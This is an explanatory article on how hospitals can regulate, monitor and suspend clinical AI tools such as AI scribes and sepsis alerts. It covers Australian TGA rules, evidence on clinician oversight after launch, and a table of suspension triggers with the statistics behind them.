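Under the TGA's guidance, scribes that only record, transcribe and translate are not medical devices. A supplier that wants to add a medical function must apply to have it included on the national register before supplying it, according to the TGA's *Digital Scribes* page. But The Medical Republic's *TGA flags compliance action on AI scribes as review finds safety concerns* (2026) reports that some suppliers had not sought approval, as an official told a conference in August. The official also found a lack of monitoring controls and announced that the regulator was moving to enforcement.

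The Australian Commission on Safety and Quality in Health Care warns that clinicians may not be notified of such changes, so a hospital cannot count on hearing about them. It can check for itself by running the same few recorded consultations through every new version and looking for anything in the note that nobody said. The log also needs to distinguish correcting a draft, such as deleting a misheard word, from rejecting a recommendation, such as deleting a suggested blood test. If it counts both as edits, the figures will not show the new function.

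### Who keeps watching after launch

All of this depends on clinicians continuing to check the tool after it goes live, and there is little published evidence that they do. *AI Deployment Ends Clinician Safety Oversight* (Yesil, 2026) describes a review of 12 studies of deployed clinical AI. Nearly all the projects had involved clinicians in development and testing, but none of the studies reported a formal arrangement for clinicians to continue their oversight.

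Yesil overstates the finding by concluding that human oversight vanishes when the software goes live. A paper about building and testing a tool may not describe what came later. Even if the 12 were a random sample and their reports were complete, up to about a quarter of all projects could still have had such an arrangement. *Beyond Model Development in Healthcare AI* (2026), a review of reviews, concludes more cautiously that oversight after launch is poorly specified and unevenly practised, but not absent.

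Some hospitals do monitor their tools. *End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians* (2026) describes an AI agent inside a hospital's record system, with continuous technical monitoring and live feedback from clinicians, but calls such cases rare. In a national sample of US hospitals cited in *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration* (2026), 58.1% did some post-launch monitoring in 2024. Most of those hospitals had no continuous check for declining performance, and monitoring by technical staff is not the same as oversight by clinicians.

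The Joint Commission and the Coalition for Health AI ask hospitals to name who is responsible for monitoring each tool, and to check tools that influence clinical decisions more often than those that help with paperwork. They recommend rechecking tools after updates, testing them regularly against known results, and using a dashboard. Hospitals can use their existing quality and safety teams for this.

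The person responsible also needs the power to act. *From Pilot Trap to Institutional Capacity* (2026) warns that clinicians' feedback may never reach anyone with authority to change the system. *Operationalizing AI-Enabled Cardiovascular Biomarkers* (2026) recommends a named clinical owner, and that the hospital keep its own record of the version in use, independently of the supplier.

### When to suspend the tool

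Hospitals will struggle to decide fairly whether to stop a tool during a crisis, when the supplier is promising a fix and the ward is used to the alerts. *Clinical Harness for Governable Medical AI Skill Ecosystems* (2026) therefore recommends that hospitals set triggers in advance for adjusting, suspending, retesting or retiring a tool. It does not give figures for a sepsis alert, but a hospital could choose limits like these.

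| Trigger | Who decides, and how soon | Action |
|---|---|---|
| One patient's results appear under another's name | Nurse in charge, at once | Suspend the tool on every ward and score patients on paper |
| Staff cannot reject an alert or cancel an order it started | Nurse in charge, at once | Suspend it |
| The tool produces a kind of output that nobody approved | Local lead, the same day | Switch off the new function, or the whole tool if that is impossible |
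| No alert for 16 or more of 50 patients with sepsis | Clinical owner, within a week | Review the missed cases, and narrow the use if they have something in common |
| No alert for 20 or more of 50 | Clinical owner, the same day | Suspend it, unless the ward would miss more patients without it |
| Fewer than 20% of alerts are right in two reviews running | Clinical owner, within a month | Raise the threshold, or exclude the patients who cause most false alerts |

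A single event is enough for the first three, because each means that staff can no longer trust or control the tool. The others allow for chance. A tool that normally misses 10 of 50 patients in a period will, by chance alone, miss 16 or more in about 3 of every 100 periods, and 20 or more in only about 1 of every 1,000.

Suspending a tool can also harm patients. A tool that misses 20 of 50 patients still finds 30. If the ward's paper scores would find only 25, switching the tool off could leave five more patients without prompt treatment. But nurses who trust the tool may have stopped checking patients who have no alert, and would start again if it were off. The hospital can estimate how well the ward would do without the tool from the practice shifts in which staff score patients on paper.

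After a suspension, someone has to look for patients whom the fault may have affected. Before the tool returns, the local lead should rerun the cases it got wrong, repeat the original test cases to check that the repair hasn't broken something else, and run the tool for a time without showing staff the results. The hospital should set the pass mark before anyone sees those results. If the repaired tool still finds no more patients than the paper scores do, the hospital should retire it.
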